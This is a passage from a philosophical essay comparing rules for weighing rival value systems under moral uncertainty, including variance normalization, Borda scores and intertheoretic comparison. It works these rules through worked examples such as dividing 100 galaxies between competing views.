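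If influence is just the chance of being decisive, theories have equal say when the average absolute difference in value between two randomly chosen options is the same for all of them. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call this mean absolute difference normalization.

But a theory has more to gain from some decisions than from others. For a utilitarian, deciding whether a million people die matters far more than deciding whether someone gets a pinprick. The measure of influence therefore multiplies the chance of reversing each pair by how much the theory gains from the reversal. If the gap between two options is three times as large, a reversal is three times as likely and worth three times as much, so the pair counts nine times as much. The average squared difference between two randomly chosen options is exactly twice the variance, so equal influence now means equal variance.

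This step needs a unit for the gain, which seems to presuppose the scale we are looking for. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord require the gain to be measured on the same scale used to make the decision. Doubling a theory's scale factor then doubles both its chance of reversing a pair and the measured gain from doing so, which quadruples its influence. Each theory therefore has exactly one scale factor that gives it the required influence.

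The proof also assumes that we know nothing about what everyone else wants, so that relabelling the options would not change the probabilities. When dividing galaxies, however, we know more than this. A system will usually rate receiving 41 galaxies about as highly as receiving 40. Neighbouring divisions therefore tend to be nearly tied, and a little extra credence can reverse their order more easily than it can reverse the order of two very different divisions. If we took this into account, differences between neighbouring divisions would count for more, and equal influence would no longer require equal variance.

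The next table compares the four rules in the running example, again counting every division equally.

| Rule | Quantity treated as equal | Satiable view gets 10 galaxies if its weight is above | All-or-nothing view gets 60 if its weight is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | distance from worst to best | 9.1% | 37.5% |
| Variance | average squared distance from the mean | 5.7% | 50.5% |
| Mean absolute deviation | average distance from the median | 2.0% | 49.0% |
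| Mean absolute difference | average distance between two options | 2.7% | 46.4% |

At equal weights, variance normalization is the only one of the four rules that allocates nothing to the all-or-nothing view. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively prefer it because it is the only rule that both arguments can support. This shared support would count for more if the arguments favoured variance for independent reasons, but the squares in the distance argument come from choosing Euclidean distance. Only the voting argument gives a reason for squaring that relates to influence.

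Equal say holds on average over many possible rivals and decisions, so it doesn't guarantee that everyone benefits in a given case. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers cooperation between agents in distant parts of the universe who cannot communicate. In one example, the first agent can give up 1 unit of utility to benefit the second by 3, but the second cannot benefit the first. Their utility functions have the same variance, so the normalized sum is highest when the first agent makes the sacrifice and ends up worse off than without a compromise. Treutlein thinks a rational agent would refuse to take part.

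The two utility functions in this example contain the same four numbers, apart from a constant, so range normalization and the other statistical rules give the same result. The objection matters most when the parties are free to walk away. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare a bargaining rule with a weighted sum whose scale comes from the structure of each theory's utilities. They find that both have many desirable properties, and leave open which is better.

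### Why the options need a measure

The variance of a utility function depends on how we count options. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with two theories that have the same variance, 54, over four options. One theory rates the options 18, 16, 6 and 0, and the other rates them 10, 4, 4 and 22. Now suppose there are two morally equivalent ways to carry out the last option. If we count them as separate options, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses about 5% of its influence relative to the first.

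To prevent this, MacAskill and colleagues assign each option a measure, or size, with all the measures adding up to 1. If the last option has a measure of 1/4 and its two versions get 1/8 each, splitting it changes neither theory's variance. Range normalization doesn't need a measure, because repeating a number doesn't change the highest or the lowest.

In the running example, counting every division equally is already a choice of measure. We could instead treat the galaxies as distinct and count each possible assignment equally. There are about 10^29 ways to give each side 50 galaxies, but only one way to give the linear view all 100, so almost all assignments are close to an even split. The linear view's standard deviation falls from 28.87 to 5, and the all-or-nothing view now needs a weight of about 67%. The satiable view reaches its maximum utility under almost every assignment, so it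 needs a weight of only about one in three billion. The thresholds for range normalization stay the same.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord base the measure on the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the credences the person starts with before taking any evidence into account. Since this prior never changes, neither does the scale. If the measure came from current credences about which options will arise, the scale would change as people made decisions and learned about the world. Someone might then choose an option while knowing that, having chosen it, they would wish they had chosen differently. Cotton-Barratt et al. prefer a version that covers all the decisions one might face, averaging the variance over possible option sets, weighted by the prior probability of facing each.

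A fixed prior doesn't have to be sensible. Subjective Bayesians, who allow rational people to start from different credences, see it as simply a psychological fact about the person. When rival value systems divide resources, there may not be a single decision-maker whose prior we could use. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord discuss the similar case of people with different priors, and reply that any coherent way of combining people's preferences needs a shared set of probabilities. That may be true, but other methods don't use those probabilities to decide how much influence each party has.

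Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, doubts that there is a natural measure that would keep irrelevant empirical details from affecting the result. Tarsney was criticizing a rule based on rankings, but variance normalization needs the same kind of measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises the same doubt about variance normalization. The doubt is serious in the galaxy example, because switching from one reasonable way of counting to another lowers the satiable view's threshold from 5.7% to almost nothing.

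In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) applied variance normalization to artificial agents that make a series of choices and learn from the results. Earlier work hadn't explained which variance to equalize in that setting, so they used each theory's average variance over the time steps. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that variance normalization can recommend a series of choices that is, according to every theory, worse in expectation than the opposite choices.

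### When the variance is infinite

Unlike range normalization, variance normalization can handle some value systems that lack a best or worst option. MacAskill and colleagues point out that such a system can still have a finite variance if extreme options have a small enough measure. Suppose the options are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with measures of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A system that gives each option a utility equal to its number has no best option, but its variance is 2.

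This works only if utilities don't grow too fast. If each option is 40% better than the one before, starting from 1.4, the variance is about 44. If each is 50% better, starting from 1.5, the mean is 3 but the variance is infinite. The standard deviation is about 1,080 for the first 100 options and about 391,000 for the first 200. As we include more options, every normalized difference shrinks towards zero, so the system loses all its influence, whatever its weight. The voting-power theorem requires the relevant quantities to be finite, which excludes such cases.

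Rules based on absolute differences need only a finite mean, so they still work when each option is 50% better than the last. If utilities double at each step, the mean is infinite too, and those rules also fail.

The same problem can arise with just 100 galaxies. Suppose the linear view's rival has utility ln y, where y is the number of galaxies it receives. Its utility falls without limit as y approaches zero, so range normalization cannot give it a scale. But its standard deviation is 1 if we count every division equally. If the two views have equal weight, variance normalization then gives the rival about 29 galaxies.

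If the rival has utility −1/y instead, the variance of its utility is infinite. We can make the variance finite by considering only divisions that give the rival at least some minimum share, but the result then depends on that minimum. At equal weights, the rival gets about 18 galaxies if the minimum is one galaxy, about 5.4 if it is a hundredth of a galaxy, and about 1.7 if it is a ten-thousandth. The rival therefore gets fewer galaxies when we include smaller shares among the options, even though receiving almost nothing is the worst outcome for it.

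## Borda scores use rankings and ignore intensity

A value system whose utility falls without limit causes problems for rules that measure utility differences between options. Rules that use only rankings avoid these problems because the worst option ranks last however bad it is. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed one such rule, now named after him, for elections in eighteenth-century France. MacAskill and colleagues apply a weighted version of it to moral theories that rank options without specifying how much better one is than another.

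### Value systems without intensities

Gambles can reveal intensities, as in the example of the three cities, but only if a value system ranks gambles in line with expected utility. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that Kant's theory does this. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, which is worse than failing to help someone in need. To measure where lying falls between the other two, we would need a gamble between murder and failing to help that is exactly as bad as lying for sure. They think Kant's theory allows no such gamble, so it makes no sense to ask whether the gap between murder and lying is larger than the gap between lying and failing to help. They call such a theory merely ordinal. Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, also allows that moral theories may be ordinal by nature, which would make the strength of anyone's feelings irrelevant.

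MacAskill and colleagues reject discarding intensities that exist but have no common unit. Suppose options A, B and C score 10, 9 and 0 under one theory and 0, 90 and 100 under another, equally likely theory. B scores nearly as high as the best option under both. But the two rankings are exact opposites, so the Borda rule gives all three options the same score.

Ignoring intensities can also lead to a worse outcome on every theory over a series of choices. In an example from Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?*, someone has equal credence in three theories and makes three decisions, each between two options. Each time, the first option is 1 unit better on two of the theories, and the second is 10 units better on the remaining one, which is a different theory in each decision. A rule that uses only rankings follows the majority and picks the first option every time, for a total gain of 2 units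 on each theory. Picking the second option every time would have gained 10 units on each. Gustafsson lists the Borda rule among the methods with this defect. The case for the rule is therefore strongest when the theories rank options without assigning intensities.

### The score and its treatment of ties

An option's Borda score on a value system is the number of options that the system ranks below it minus the number that it ranks above it. Options that tie with it count for neither. To combine several systems, we multiply each score by the system's weight, add the results and choose the option with the highest total:

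B(option) = w₁(below₁ − above₁) + … + wₙ(belowₙ − aboveₙ)

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the rule with Julia, a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd will riot and several people will die. She could also convict him or order a retrial, which would make a riot less likely. She has credence in three theories.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
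|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | retrial, acquit, convict |
| A theory of strict duties | 31% | acquit, retrial, convict |

With three options and no ties, the best scores 2, the middle one 0 and the worst −2. The weighted totals are −0.60 for convicting, 0.68 for a retrial and −0.08 for acquitting, so Julia should order a retrial.

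A simpler definition, which MacAskill uses in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, scores each option by the number of options ranked below it. If there are no ties, this always picks the same option as the definition that also subtracts the number ranked above. If a value system has many ties, though, its simpler scores add up to less than those of a system without ties. MacAskill and colleagues consider this an arbitrary loss of voting power. Subtracting the number ranked above prevents it, because every system's scores then add up to zero.

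### Why not follow the likeliest theory or the majority?

Julia considers utilitarianism the most likely theory and convicting the option most likely to be best. But a retrial is only one percentage point less likely to be best, and she is certain that it is at least second best. MacAskill and colleagues think this certainty should outweigh the one-point difference. A rule based only on each theory's top-ranked option can't take that certainty into account.

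Pairwise-majority methods compare the options two at a time and choose any option that beats all the others. They choose a retrial here, because it beats convicting by 65% to 35% and acquitting by 69% to 31%. Voting theorists often prefer these methods to Borda's, partly because they are less open to insincere voting, though insincere voting is not possible when the rankings come from moral theories.

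MacAskill and colleagues reject pairwise-majority methods because of how these methods can respond to changes in credences. In their example, a military commander has four plans for bringing aid through enemy territory, and then hears new arguments for one of five moral theories.

| Ranking, best first | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| D, A, B, C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
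| D, A, C, B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| B, C, D, A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| C, D, B, A | 1/16 | 5/20 |

No plan beats all the others, so a pairwise method needs a further rule. The Simpson–Kramer method picks the plan whose worst defeat is the narrowest. Before the change in credence, this is D, which loses to C by 10/16 to 6/16. Afterwards it is B, which loses to both A and D by 11/20 to 9/20. But the theory that gained credence ranks D above B, so the arguments for that theory have led to a choice that it ranks lower.

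MacAskill and colleagues use the name Updating Consistency for the condition that rules this out. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that a voting method violates the corresponding condition for elections if it always picks the pairwise winner when there is one. Rules that award points for each place in a ranking satisfy the condition. In the commander's case, the Borda rule moves from A, the worst plan on the theory that gained credence, to D, the second best on that theory.

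MacAskill and colleagues add a condition called Cancellation to single out the Borda rule from other scoring rules. It requires all options to tie if, in every pair, each option is equally likely to be the better one. H. P. Young proved in 1974 that only the Borda rule satisfies both this condition and the usual requirements on scoring rules. But if two equally likely theories rank three options in opposite orders, Cancellation makes all three equally good, while someone might prefer the middle option as a compromise. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this preference resembles risk aversion, and that someone who is neutral about risk elsewhere should be neutral here too.

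### The rule applied to 100 galaxies

Suppose the options are the 101 ways to divide the galaxies in whole numbers. The linear view ranks an option that gives it x galaxies above x options and below the other 100 − x, so that option scores 2x − 100.

For the satiable view, receiving nothing has 100 options above it and scores −100. Receiving ten galaxies ties with every larger amount, so it has ten options below it and none above, and scores 10. Giving the satiable view ten galaxies therefore raises its score by 110 and lowers the linear view's by 20. If the satiable view has weight w, it receives them when 110w > 20(1 − w), that is, when w is above 20/130, or about 15.4%.

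For the all-or-nothing view, the 41 divisions that give it at least 60 galaxies each score 60, and the other 60 divisions each score −41. Receiving 60 galaxies therefore raises its score by 101 points, while the linear view's score falls by 120, from 100 to −20. The all-or-nothing view gets the 60 galaxies only if its weight is above 120/221, or about 54.3%.

If we count only the options ranked below, the all-or-nothing view gains 60 points from receiving 60 galaxies and the linear view loses 60, so there is a tie at equal weights. The satiable view gains 10 points from receiving ten galaxies and the linear view loses 10, so the satiable view also needs half the weight. This scoring also fails the Top-Heavy test, because the satiable view's scores span 10 points and its mirror image's span 100. Subtracting the number of options above from the number below gives both a span of 110.

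| Rule | Satiable view gets 10 galaxies if its weight is above | All-or-nothing view gets 60 if its weight is above |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 9.1% | 37.5% |
| Variance | 5.7% | 50.5% |
| Borda, below minus above | 15.4% | 54.3% |
| Borda, below only | 50% | 50% |
| Pairwise majority | 50% | 50% |

The Borda rule treats a view with utility y the same as one with utility √y, ln y or −1/y, because they all rank larger shares above smaller ones. Whenever two such views compete, the one with more weight gets all the galaxies. For example, two views with logarithmic utilities on a common scale and weights of 51% and 49% would split the galaxies 51 to 49 under the weighted sum, but 100 to 0 under the Borda rule. MacAskill and colleagues wouldn't use the rule here, since these views have intensities. But diminishing returns are a large part of what makes compromise over resources possible, so a method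 that ignores them is badly suited to dividing galaxies between views that have them.

### Do rank gaps stand in for intensities?

In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) objects that the Borda rule doesn't respect merely ordinal theories. Adding up the scores requires treating every step in a ranking as equally large. Infinitely many other sets of numbers fit the same ranking, and Tarsney thinks the choice of equal steps is arbitrary unless the ranking reflects hidden intensities.

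In elections, Borda scores may well reflect intensity. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, criticizes Arrow's requirement that the ranking of two options depend only on preferences between those two, because it prevents a voting rule from responding to how strongly voters feel. Maskin's weaker condition lets the rule also consider how many candidates a voter places between the two. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) shows that some rules very different from Borda's also meet this condition when there are three candidates, though in other cases only the Borda rule does. If a voter puts ten candidates between two others, that is some evidence that the voter sees a large difference between them. But this defence of the Borda rule doesn't apply to merely ordinal theories, for which MacAskill and colleagues recommend it, because those theories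 have no intensities to reveal.

Defenders of the Borda rule reply that it is only a principled way to reach a decision and makes no claim about how theories actually compare. This answers the charge that it misdescribes the theories, but it doesn't explain why an extra option ranked between A and B should strengthen the case for A. MacAskill acknowledges a version of this problem in his interview with Muehlhauser. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a theory that ranks A one step above B and 1% in a theory that ranks B 100 steps above A. If the scores are based on all possible options, B wins, which MacAskill thinks looks like "faking" a measure of value where there is none.

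Rank gaps can be misleading. Under the satiable view, the first ten galaxies are equally valuable, but the tenth raises the view's Borda score by 92 points and each of the others raises it by only 2. Giving it nine galaxies would raise its score by 18 points and lower the linear view's by 18, so nine would be worth giving only if the satiable view had at least half the weight, whereas a weight of 15.4% is enough to justify giving it ten.

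### Cloned options

Borda scores also change when one option becomes several. MacAskill and colleagues consider Sophie, who sees a runaway train heading for five people. She can do nothing, flip a switch so that the train kills one person on another track, or push a large man in front of it. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism and 30% in each of two Kantian theories.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
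|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 40% | switch, push, nothing |
| Simple Kantianism | 30% | nothing, then switch and push tied |
| Sophisticated Kantianism | 30% | nothing, switch, push |

Flipping the switch wins with 0.5 points to 0.4 for doing nothing. Now suppose the switch can be flipped left or right, with the same result. Each way of flipping it still scores 0.5, but doing nothing rises to 0.6 and wins. It seems implausible that adding a second, equivalent way to flip the switch should change which option wins.

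Adding options that nobody chooses can also change how galaxies are divided. At equal weights, the all-or-nothing view receives nothing. But if there are 21 equally good ways to carry out the division that gives it 70 galaxies, and we count each as a separate option, it receives 60.

MacAskill and colleagues solve this problem with a measure over the options, as they do for variance normalization. An option's score is the total measure of the options below it minus the total measure of those above it. The measure also keeps the scores finite when there are infinitely many options.

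This solves the clone problem if we already have a measure, but Tarsney's doubt that a natural one exists was originally an objection to the Borda rule. If we count each assignment of distinct galaxies equally, the all-or-nothing view's threshold rises from 54.3% to about 66%, and the satiable view's threshold falls below one in a quadrillion.

The Borda rule gives equal weight to every comparison between two options, so clones and clearly inferior options can affect the result. In *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, Nehring (2018) proposes a different repair, which lets the weights depend on the parties' rankings. This avoids the need for a measure from outside the value systems, but the rankings then affect both the scores and the weights.

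### Unranked options and approval voting

The Borda rule needs complete rankings, but some value systems leave options unranked without treating them as equally good. For example, a system might rank one world full of happy people, A, just above another with slightly fewer, A⁻, but rank neither against a world of great art, B. We could extend the rule by ignoring unranked pairs. Then A scores 1, B scores 0 and A⁻ scores −1. This puts B between the other two, although the system ranks B neither below A nor above A⁻.

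Approval voting doesn't create such a ranking. Each system approves some of the options, and the option approved by systems with the most total weight wins. A system could approve every option that it doesn't consider worse than another, which here means A and B. Tarsney points out that this is close to choosing the option most likely to be permissible.

The method is simple, but it discards even more information. If each of Julia's theories approves only its best option, convicting wins with 35%, the result that led MacAskill and colleagues to the Borda rule. If each approves everything except its worst option, a retrial wins with 100%. A ranking doesn't determine how many options a theory should approve. In the running example, the satiable view approves every division that gives it at least ten galaxies. If it has more weight than the linear view, all these divisions tie, including the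 one that gives it 90 more galaxies than it can use.

### Tarsney's alternatives

For merely ordinal theories, Tarsney suggests a pairwise method that sometimes leaves several options open. Option X covers option Y if X beats Y, X beats everything that Y beats, and everything that beats X also beats Y. One may choose any option that no other option covers, and these options form the McKelvey uncovered set.

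A retrial covers both of Julia's other options, so she must order one. The commander may choose A, B or D before the change and A, C or D after it. The theory that gained credence ranks C above B, so the change is an improvement on that theory. The method therefore avoids the Simpson–Kramer method's fault in this case. But when there are only two value systems, the one with more weight determines the result for every pair on which they disagree, and the other can only break ties. The satiable view would need half the weight to guarantee its ten galaxies, although the linear view would lose very little without them.

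Decisions often involve both merely ordinal theories and theories with intensities. MacAskill proposes turning the rankings into Borda scores and giving these scores the same variance as the other theories' utilities. Tarsney imagines a million options and ten merely ordinal theories, which all agree that only a hundred of the options are any good. Nine of the theories rank the bad options in detail, and the tenth treats them as equally bad. The tenth theory's scores therefore have a much smaller variance, and rescaling makes each step in its ranking of the good options count about 58 times as much as a step in any of the other rankings. It gets this great influence over the choice between good options because it is indifferent between options that nobody would choose.

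Tarsney also shows that the proposal violates Updating Consistency. Suppose someone has 4/7 credence in an ordinal theory that ranks A above B above C, and 3/7 in a theory that assigns them values of 0, 10 and 20. After rescaling, the theories favour A and C equally strongly, so A wins because the ordinal theory is more likely. The person then realizes that the facts may be different, and gives 2/9 credence to the possibility that the second theory is true but the values are 20, 10 and 0. The second theory now has 5/9 credence in total, with expected values of 8, 10 and 12, so C wins. The new possibility favours A, but adding it changes the choice from A to C. Tarsney concludes that hardly any plausible rule will satisfy Updating Consistency in full, which weakens the main argument for preferring the Borda rule to pairwise methods.

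Tarsney tentatively prefers a two-stage procedure. The first stage combines theories of the same kind by the rule that suits them best, and the second combines the results using only the information that every theory provides. For example, Betty can stop a runaway truck and save five people, but only by killing its innocent driver and destroying the art he is carrying. She has 30% credence in a theory that values only pleasure, on which killing him is 70 units better, and 30% in a comparable theory that also values art, on which it is 130 units worse. Another 25% goes to a theory that requires her to kill him and 15% to one that forbids it. Adding up credences gives 55% for killing him. In the two-stage procedure, the comparable theories first combine into a single verdict against killing him, since 0.3 × 130 is more than 0.3 × 70. That verdict carries their combined 60% credence into the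 second stage, where a total of 75% opposes killing him. The procedure uses intensities only where theories are comparable, but Tarsney acknowledges that it violates Updating Consistency too.

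## Comparing value systems by what they say

In Betty's case, Tarsney could weigh 70 units on one theory against 130 on another because both theories value pleasure, which gave them a common unit. The rules described so far could not have supplied that unit, because they use only the pattern of scores or ranks that a value system gives to the options and ignore what the system values. If two systems value the same thing for the same reason, we can measure both in units of that thing without rescaling either.

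### How rescaling can misrepresent a value system

MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalization only for theories that have no true comparison. They deny that this or any similar rule shows how theories really compare. In one of their examples, two forms of utilitarianism agree about human welfare, but one counts only humans, while the other counts all sentient creatures and gives an animal's life half the value of a human's.

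| Option | Humans only | All sentient creatures | All sentient creatures, range-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one exists | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

Before normalization, a human life has the same value on both theories, and the world contains more value on the theory that counts animals. Range normalization divides the value of a human life on that theory by five, and variance normalization divides it by about 4.6. On either scale, someone who comes to care about animals must therefore also come to care less about people.

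Another example is Meursault, who gradually becomes a nihilist. He first decides that art has no value, then that other people don't matter, and finally that even his own happiness doesn't. It seems natural to say that he sees less at stake with each step, until nothing is left. But if every theory must have the same range or variance, the remaining values matter more each time he gives one up, and the stakes drop to zero all at once when he gives up the last.

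Two theories can have the same ranking and the same ratios of differences but differ in their stakes. Suppose someone who gives extra weight to the welfare of friends and family decides to become impartial. She might conclude that personal relationships add no value, which lowers her friends to the level of strangers. Or she might conclude that she is related to everyone in the way that matters, which raises strangers to the level of her friends. More is at stake on the second theory, which MacAskill and colleagues call an amplified version of the first. A rule that uses only the utility functions must give both theories the same scale.

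The argument assumes only that someone can hold such beliefs without making a mistake, which is hard to deny. More is at stake according to some value systems than according to others, and rescaling them to match their rivals misrepresents them. A defender of equal say could accept this and still refuse to let stakes determine influence. But normalization would then be a policy of treating value systems fairly, and would no longer measure how much each has to gain.

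### Comparison through shared principles

Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, sets out to show only that such comparisons are sometimes possible. Clara is certain that we should do as much good as we can and that pleasure is good, but she is unsure whether beauty is good too. Tarsney calls a unit of pleasure a hedon. An aestheton is the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on the theory that values both. If Clara's credence in the theory that values only pleasure is p, the expected value of an option is

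hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons

In a similar case from Tarsney's dissertation, p is 0.51. One option produces 100 hedons and no aesthetons, and the other produces 99 hedons and 1,000 aesthetons. The first is worth 100 and the second is worth 99 + 0.49 × 1,000 = 589, so the second is much better. Following the most likely theory would mean choosing the first option, giving up 1,000 aesthetons for one more hedon.

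This works only if both theories agree on why pleasure is good, as well as that it is. Clara might think that if pleasure is the only good, its value is an objective fact, but that otherwise things are good only because people value them. She would then have no reason to think a hedon is worth the same on both theories.

Theories with no value in common can sometimes be compared through a third. If Clara also has some credence in a theory that values only beauty, she can compare it with the theory that values only pleasure by using the theory that values both. Tarsney uses this idea to answer James Hudson, who described someone with 60% credence that only pleasure is good and 40% that only self-realization is. Hudson argued that this person can't have a common measure for the two, because she is sure that one of them is worthless. Tarsney replies that credence in a theory that values both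 can provide the measure, even if that theory is false. But Hudson's person has no credence left for such a theory, so the reply helps only people who think both might be valuable.

The links can also conflict. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with equal credence in three theories. A hedon is worth one unit of knowledge on the first, a unit of knowledge is worth one aestheton on the second, and an aestheton is worth two hedons on the third. Together, these rates make one hedon worth two hedons. Tarsney holds that someone with these credences should have another belief that explains why a good is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues object that this assumes a good has the same value on different theories unless there is a reason for it to differ, which sceptics deny.

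Sometimes the content of two theories only narrows the range of possible comparisons. In an example from Tarsney, Simone is unsure whether to accept utilitarianism or a theory that gives the interests of badly off people twice the weight of everyone else's. Whether this second theory gives more weight to the badly off than utilitarianism does, or less to the well off, depends on the reason for the difference. If deprivation is bad in itself, over and above the suffering it causes, the badly off get more weight. If well-off people merely lose the right to demand that others treat their interests equally, the well off get less. If the theory includes no reason, Simone can still assume that the badly off have between one and two times the weight they have under utilitarianism.

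This is enough to settle some decisions. If Simone has equal credence in the two theories, she should prefer 10 units of welfare for the well off to 6 for the badly off anywhere in that range. But if the badly off would get 7 units instead, the answer changes at a weight of 1.5.

Tarsney accepts that groups of comparable theories may be few and small. Some values are logically incompatible, while others are incomparable even on a theory that accepts both. The method may also link fewer theories when separate groups divide resources. Clara's own credences link her theories, but if one group values only pleasure and another only beauty, perhaps nobody has any credence in a theory that values both.

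### When the first galaxy counts equally

Suppose the linear and satiable views both value a galaxy for the happy lives in it, and differ only on whether it is good to have more than ten. A natural common unit is the first galaxy each view receives, which makes k equal to 1. If the satiable view has weight w, each of its first ten galaxies adds w to the weighted sum and subtracts 1 − w, so it receives them only if w is above 50%. The threshold is 5.7% under variance normalization, 9.1% under range normalization and 15.4% under the Borda rule.

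So with a weight of 49%, the satiable view gets nothing, although satisfying it completely would take only ten galaxies, a tenth of the stock, from the linear view. This seemingly harsh result follows from the premise that a galaxy does the same amount of good on either view, since giving it to the view with less weight then does less expected good. The statistical rules favour the satiable view because it assigns no value to galaxies beyond the first ten, but that is no reason to think that each of those ten is worth more.

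The premise doesn't work for the all-or-nothing view, which assigns no value to a single galaxy. We could instead compare its completed project with some number of galaxies for the linear view. If the project is worth 60 galaxies, the all-or-nothing view needs a weight above 50% to get the 60 galaxies the project requires. The threshold rises to 98.4% if the project is worth only one galaxy, and falls to 37.5%, the same as under range normalization, if it is worth all 100.

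The choice of a shared case matters even more when returns diminish gradually, because it can determine the division. Suppose the linear view's rival has a utility proportional to ln y, and the two views have equal weight. If we assume that a little more of a galaxy is worth the same to both views when the rival has 10 galaxies, the rival gets 10, because extra resources are worth more to the rival than to the linear view before that point and less after it. If we assume instead that the values are equal when the rival has 50 galaxies, it gets 50.

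One might try to avoid this by using the present situation as the shared case. A commenter on the blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests treating one dollar as worth the same on every theory, but then noticed a problem with theories that have logarithmic utility. The less we spend on such a theory, the more another dollar is worth on it, so the more we have to scale it down. For example, if the logarithmic view has 50 galaxies and a weight of 40%, treating the next bit of a galaxy as equally valuable on both views cuts its share to 33 galaxies. Repeating the calculation from there cuts it to 22, and further repetitions push it towards zero.

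### Average and total utilitarianism

Average and total utilitarianism seem easy to compare, because they rank worlds with the same number of people in the same order. In a world of N people, making one person better off by one unit raises total wellbeing by 1 and average wellbeing by 1/N. If we assume this improvement matters equally on both theories, we have to multiply average utilitarianism's numbers by N.

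In the earlier example, the population grows from 10 billion to 40 billion and average wellbeing halves. This raises total wellbeing by 80 billion and lowers the average by 4, which becomes 4N on the common scale. The table shows how much credence in average utilitarianism it takes to reject the change.

| Population of the world where the theories agree (N) | Average utilitarianism prevails if its credence is above |
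|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999999995% |
| 10 billion | 66.7% |
| 40 billion | 33.3% |
| 10^100 | about 2 in 10^90 |

If N is extreme, one theory or the other decides almost every real choice, as the first and last rows show. The two populations in the example are less arbitrary, but even they lead to opposite answers when the theories are equally likely.

A compromise value of N would not work for every decision either. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that on any fixed scale, total utilitarianism prevails once the population is large enough. For example, adding one person with a wellbeing of 2 to a world where the average is 8 raises the total by 2 whatever the population, but the fall in the average shrinks as the population grows. With equal credence in total and average utilitarianism, the total view determines the choice in any world of more than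 about 3N people.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* adds an invented theory that multiplies average wellbeing by 2 to the power of the population. For a world of a thousand people, this factor is about 10^301, so the theory would outweigh the others even if we were almost certain it was false. The post concludes that we need to normalize utilities before adding them.

Defenders of comparison by content have no good way to choose the population size N. MacAskill and colleagues admit that it is hard to see how anyone could do so without being arbitrary. Gustafsson thinks equating a unit of average wellbeing with a unit of total wellbeing is implausible, because average utilitarianism would then count for almost nothing, and that any other exchange rate seems arbitrary and even less plausible.

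An obvious shared case doesn't guarantee a balanced result either. Greaves and Ord compare the total view with one that counts only people who already exist. It is natural to assume that a present person's wellbeing matters equally on both. They consider a project to settle 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life on each planet. The project would lower the quality of life on Earth by 10% for a century. With wellbeing equated this way, the project's net benefit on the total view is 100 million times its harm on the other view, so a credence of about 1 in 100 million in the total view is enough to justify it.

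MacAskill and colleagues think the worry about very unlikely theories with enormous stakes, known as fanaticism, is a problem for decision theory in general, and that such results don't show the comparison is wrong. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Even a small chance of this would have dominated any decision about whether to go ahead, but that was no reason to think the destruction of the planet would be less bad.

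This is a good reply for the planets, where the views share a clear unit, but it doesn't help us choose N. Physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would ignite, but we can't work out from average or total utilitarianism at what population the two agree.

### A scale that exists independently of the theories

MacAskill and colleagues think a comparison between two theories can be true even if they have nothing in common. They defend a universal scale, on which options have amounts of choice-worthiness much as objects have mass.

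Philosophers disagree about whether everything in the universe could have been twice as massive. Comparativists hold that the fundamental facts about mass are facts about which objects are more massive than others. Doubling every mass would leave these relations unchanged, so comparativists see no difference between our universe and the doubled one. Absolutists hold that each object has its own mass, which explains these relations, so they think the two universes differ. MacAskill and colleagues are absolutists about choice-worthiness. On their account, the difference between two options is equally large on two theories if the options would differ in choice-worthiness by the same amount whichever theory were true.

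This explains how one theory can be an amplified version of another. It also means that "utilitarianism" names infinitely many theories, one for each possible amplification, and we have to decide how likely each is. MacAskill and colleagues suggest doing this as we do the rest of ethics, using intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. For example, if the woman who became impartial did so because she wanted a simpler theory, she should probably conclude that relationships add no value. If she was struck by how arbitrary it is who her relatives are, she should probably value strangers as much as she already values her friends. She has no reason to adopt a version on which strangers matter a million times as much as she used to think.

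Gustafsson suggests that we need a non-arbitrary exchange rate between theories, rather than a universal scale. Currencies, after all, have exchange rates without an international currency. A universal scale would allow one rate to be correct, but we still wouldn't know which one. Constructivists, who think that people make the scale instead of discovering it, would also have to choose a rate.

Spreading our credence over different rates doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we fix the scale of total utilitarianism and are almost sure that it agrees with average utilitarianism about one-person worlds, but think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that they agree instead about worlds of 10^100 people. Average utilitarianism's expected scale factor is then about 10^88, so it determines almost every decision. Greaves and Ord recommend having very low credence in "hysterical" versions of a theory,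 which greatly exaggerate its stakes. But for total utilitarianism to prevail in the example with 40 billion people, even at equal credence in the two theories, the one-in-a-trillion chance would have to be reduced to below about 2 in 10^90.

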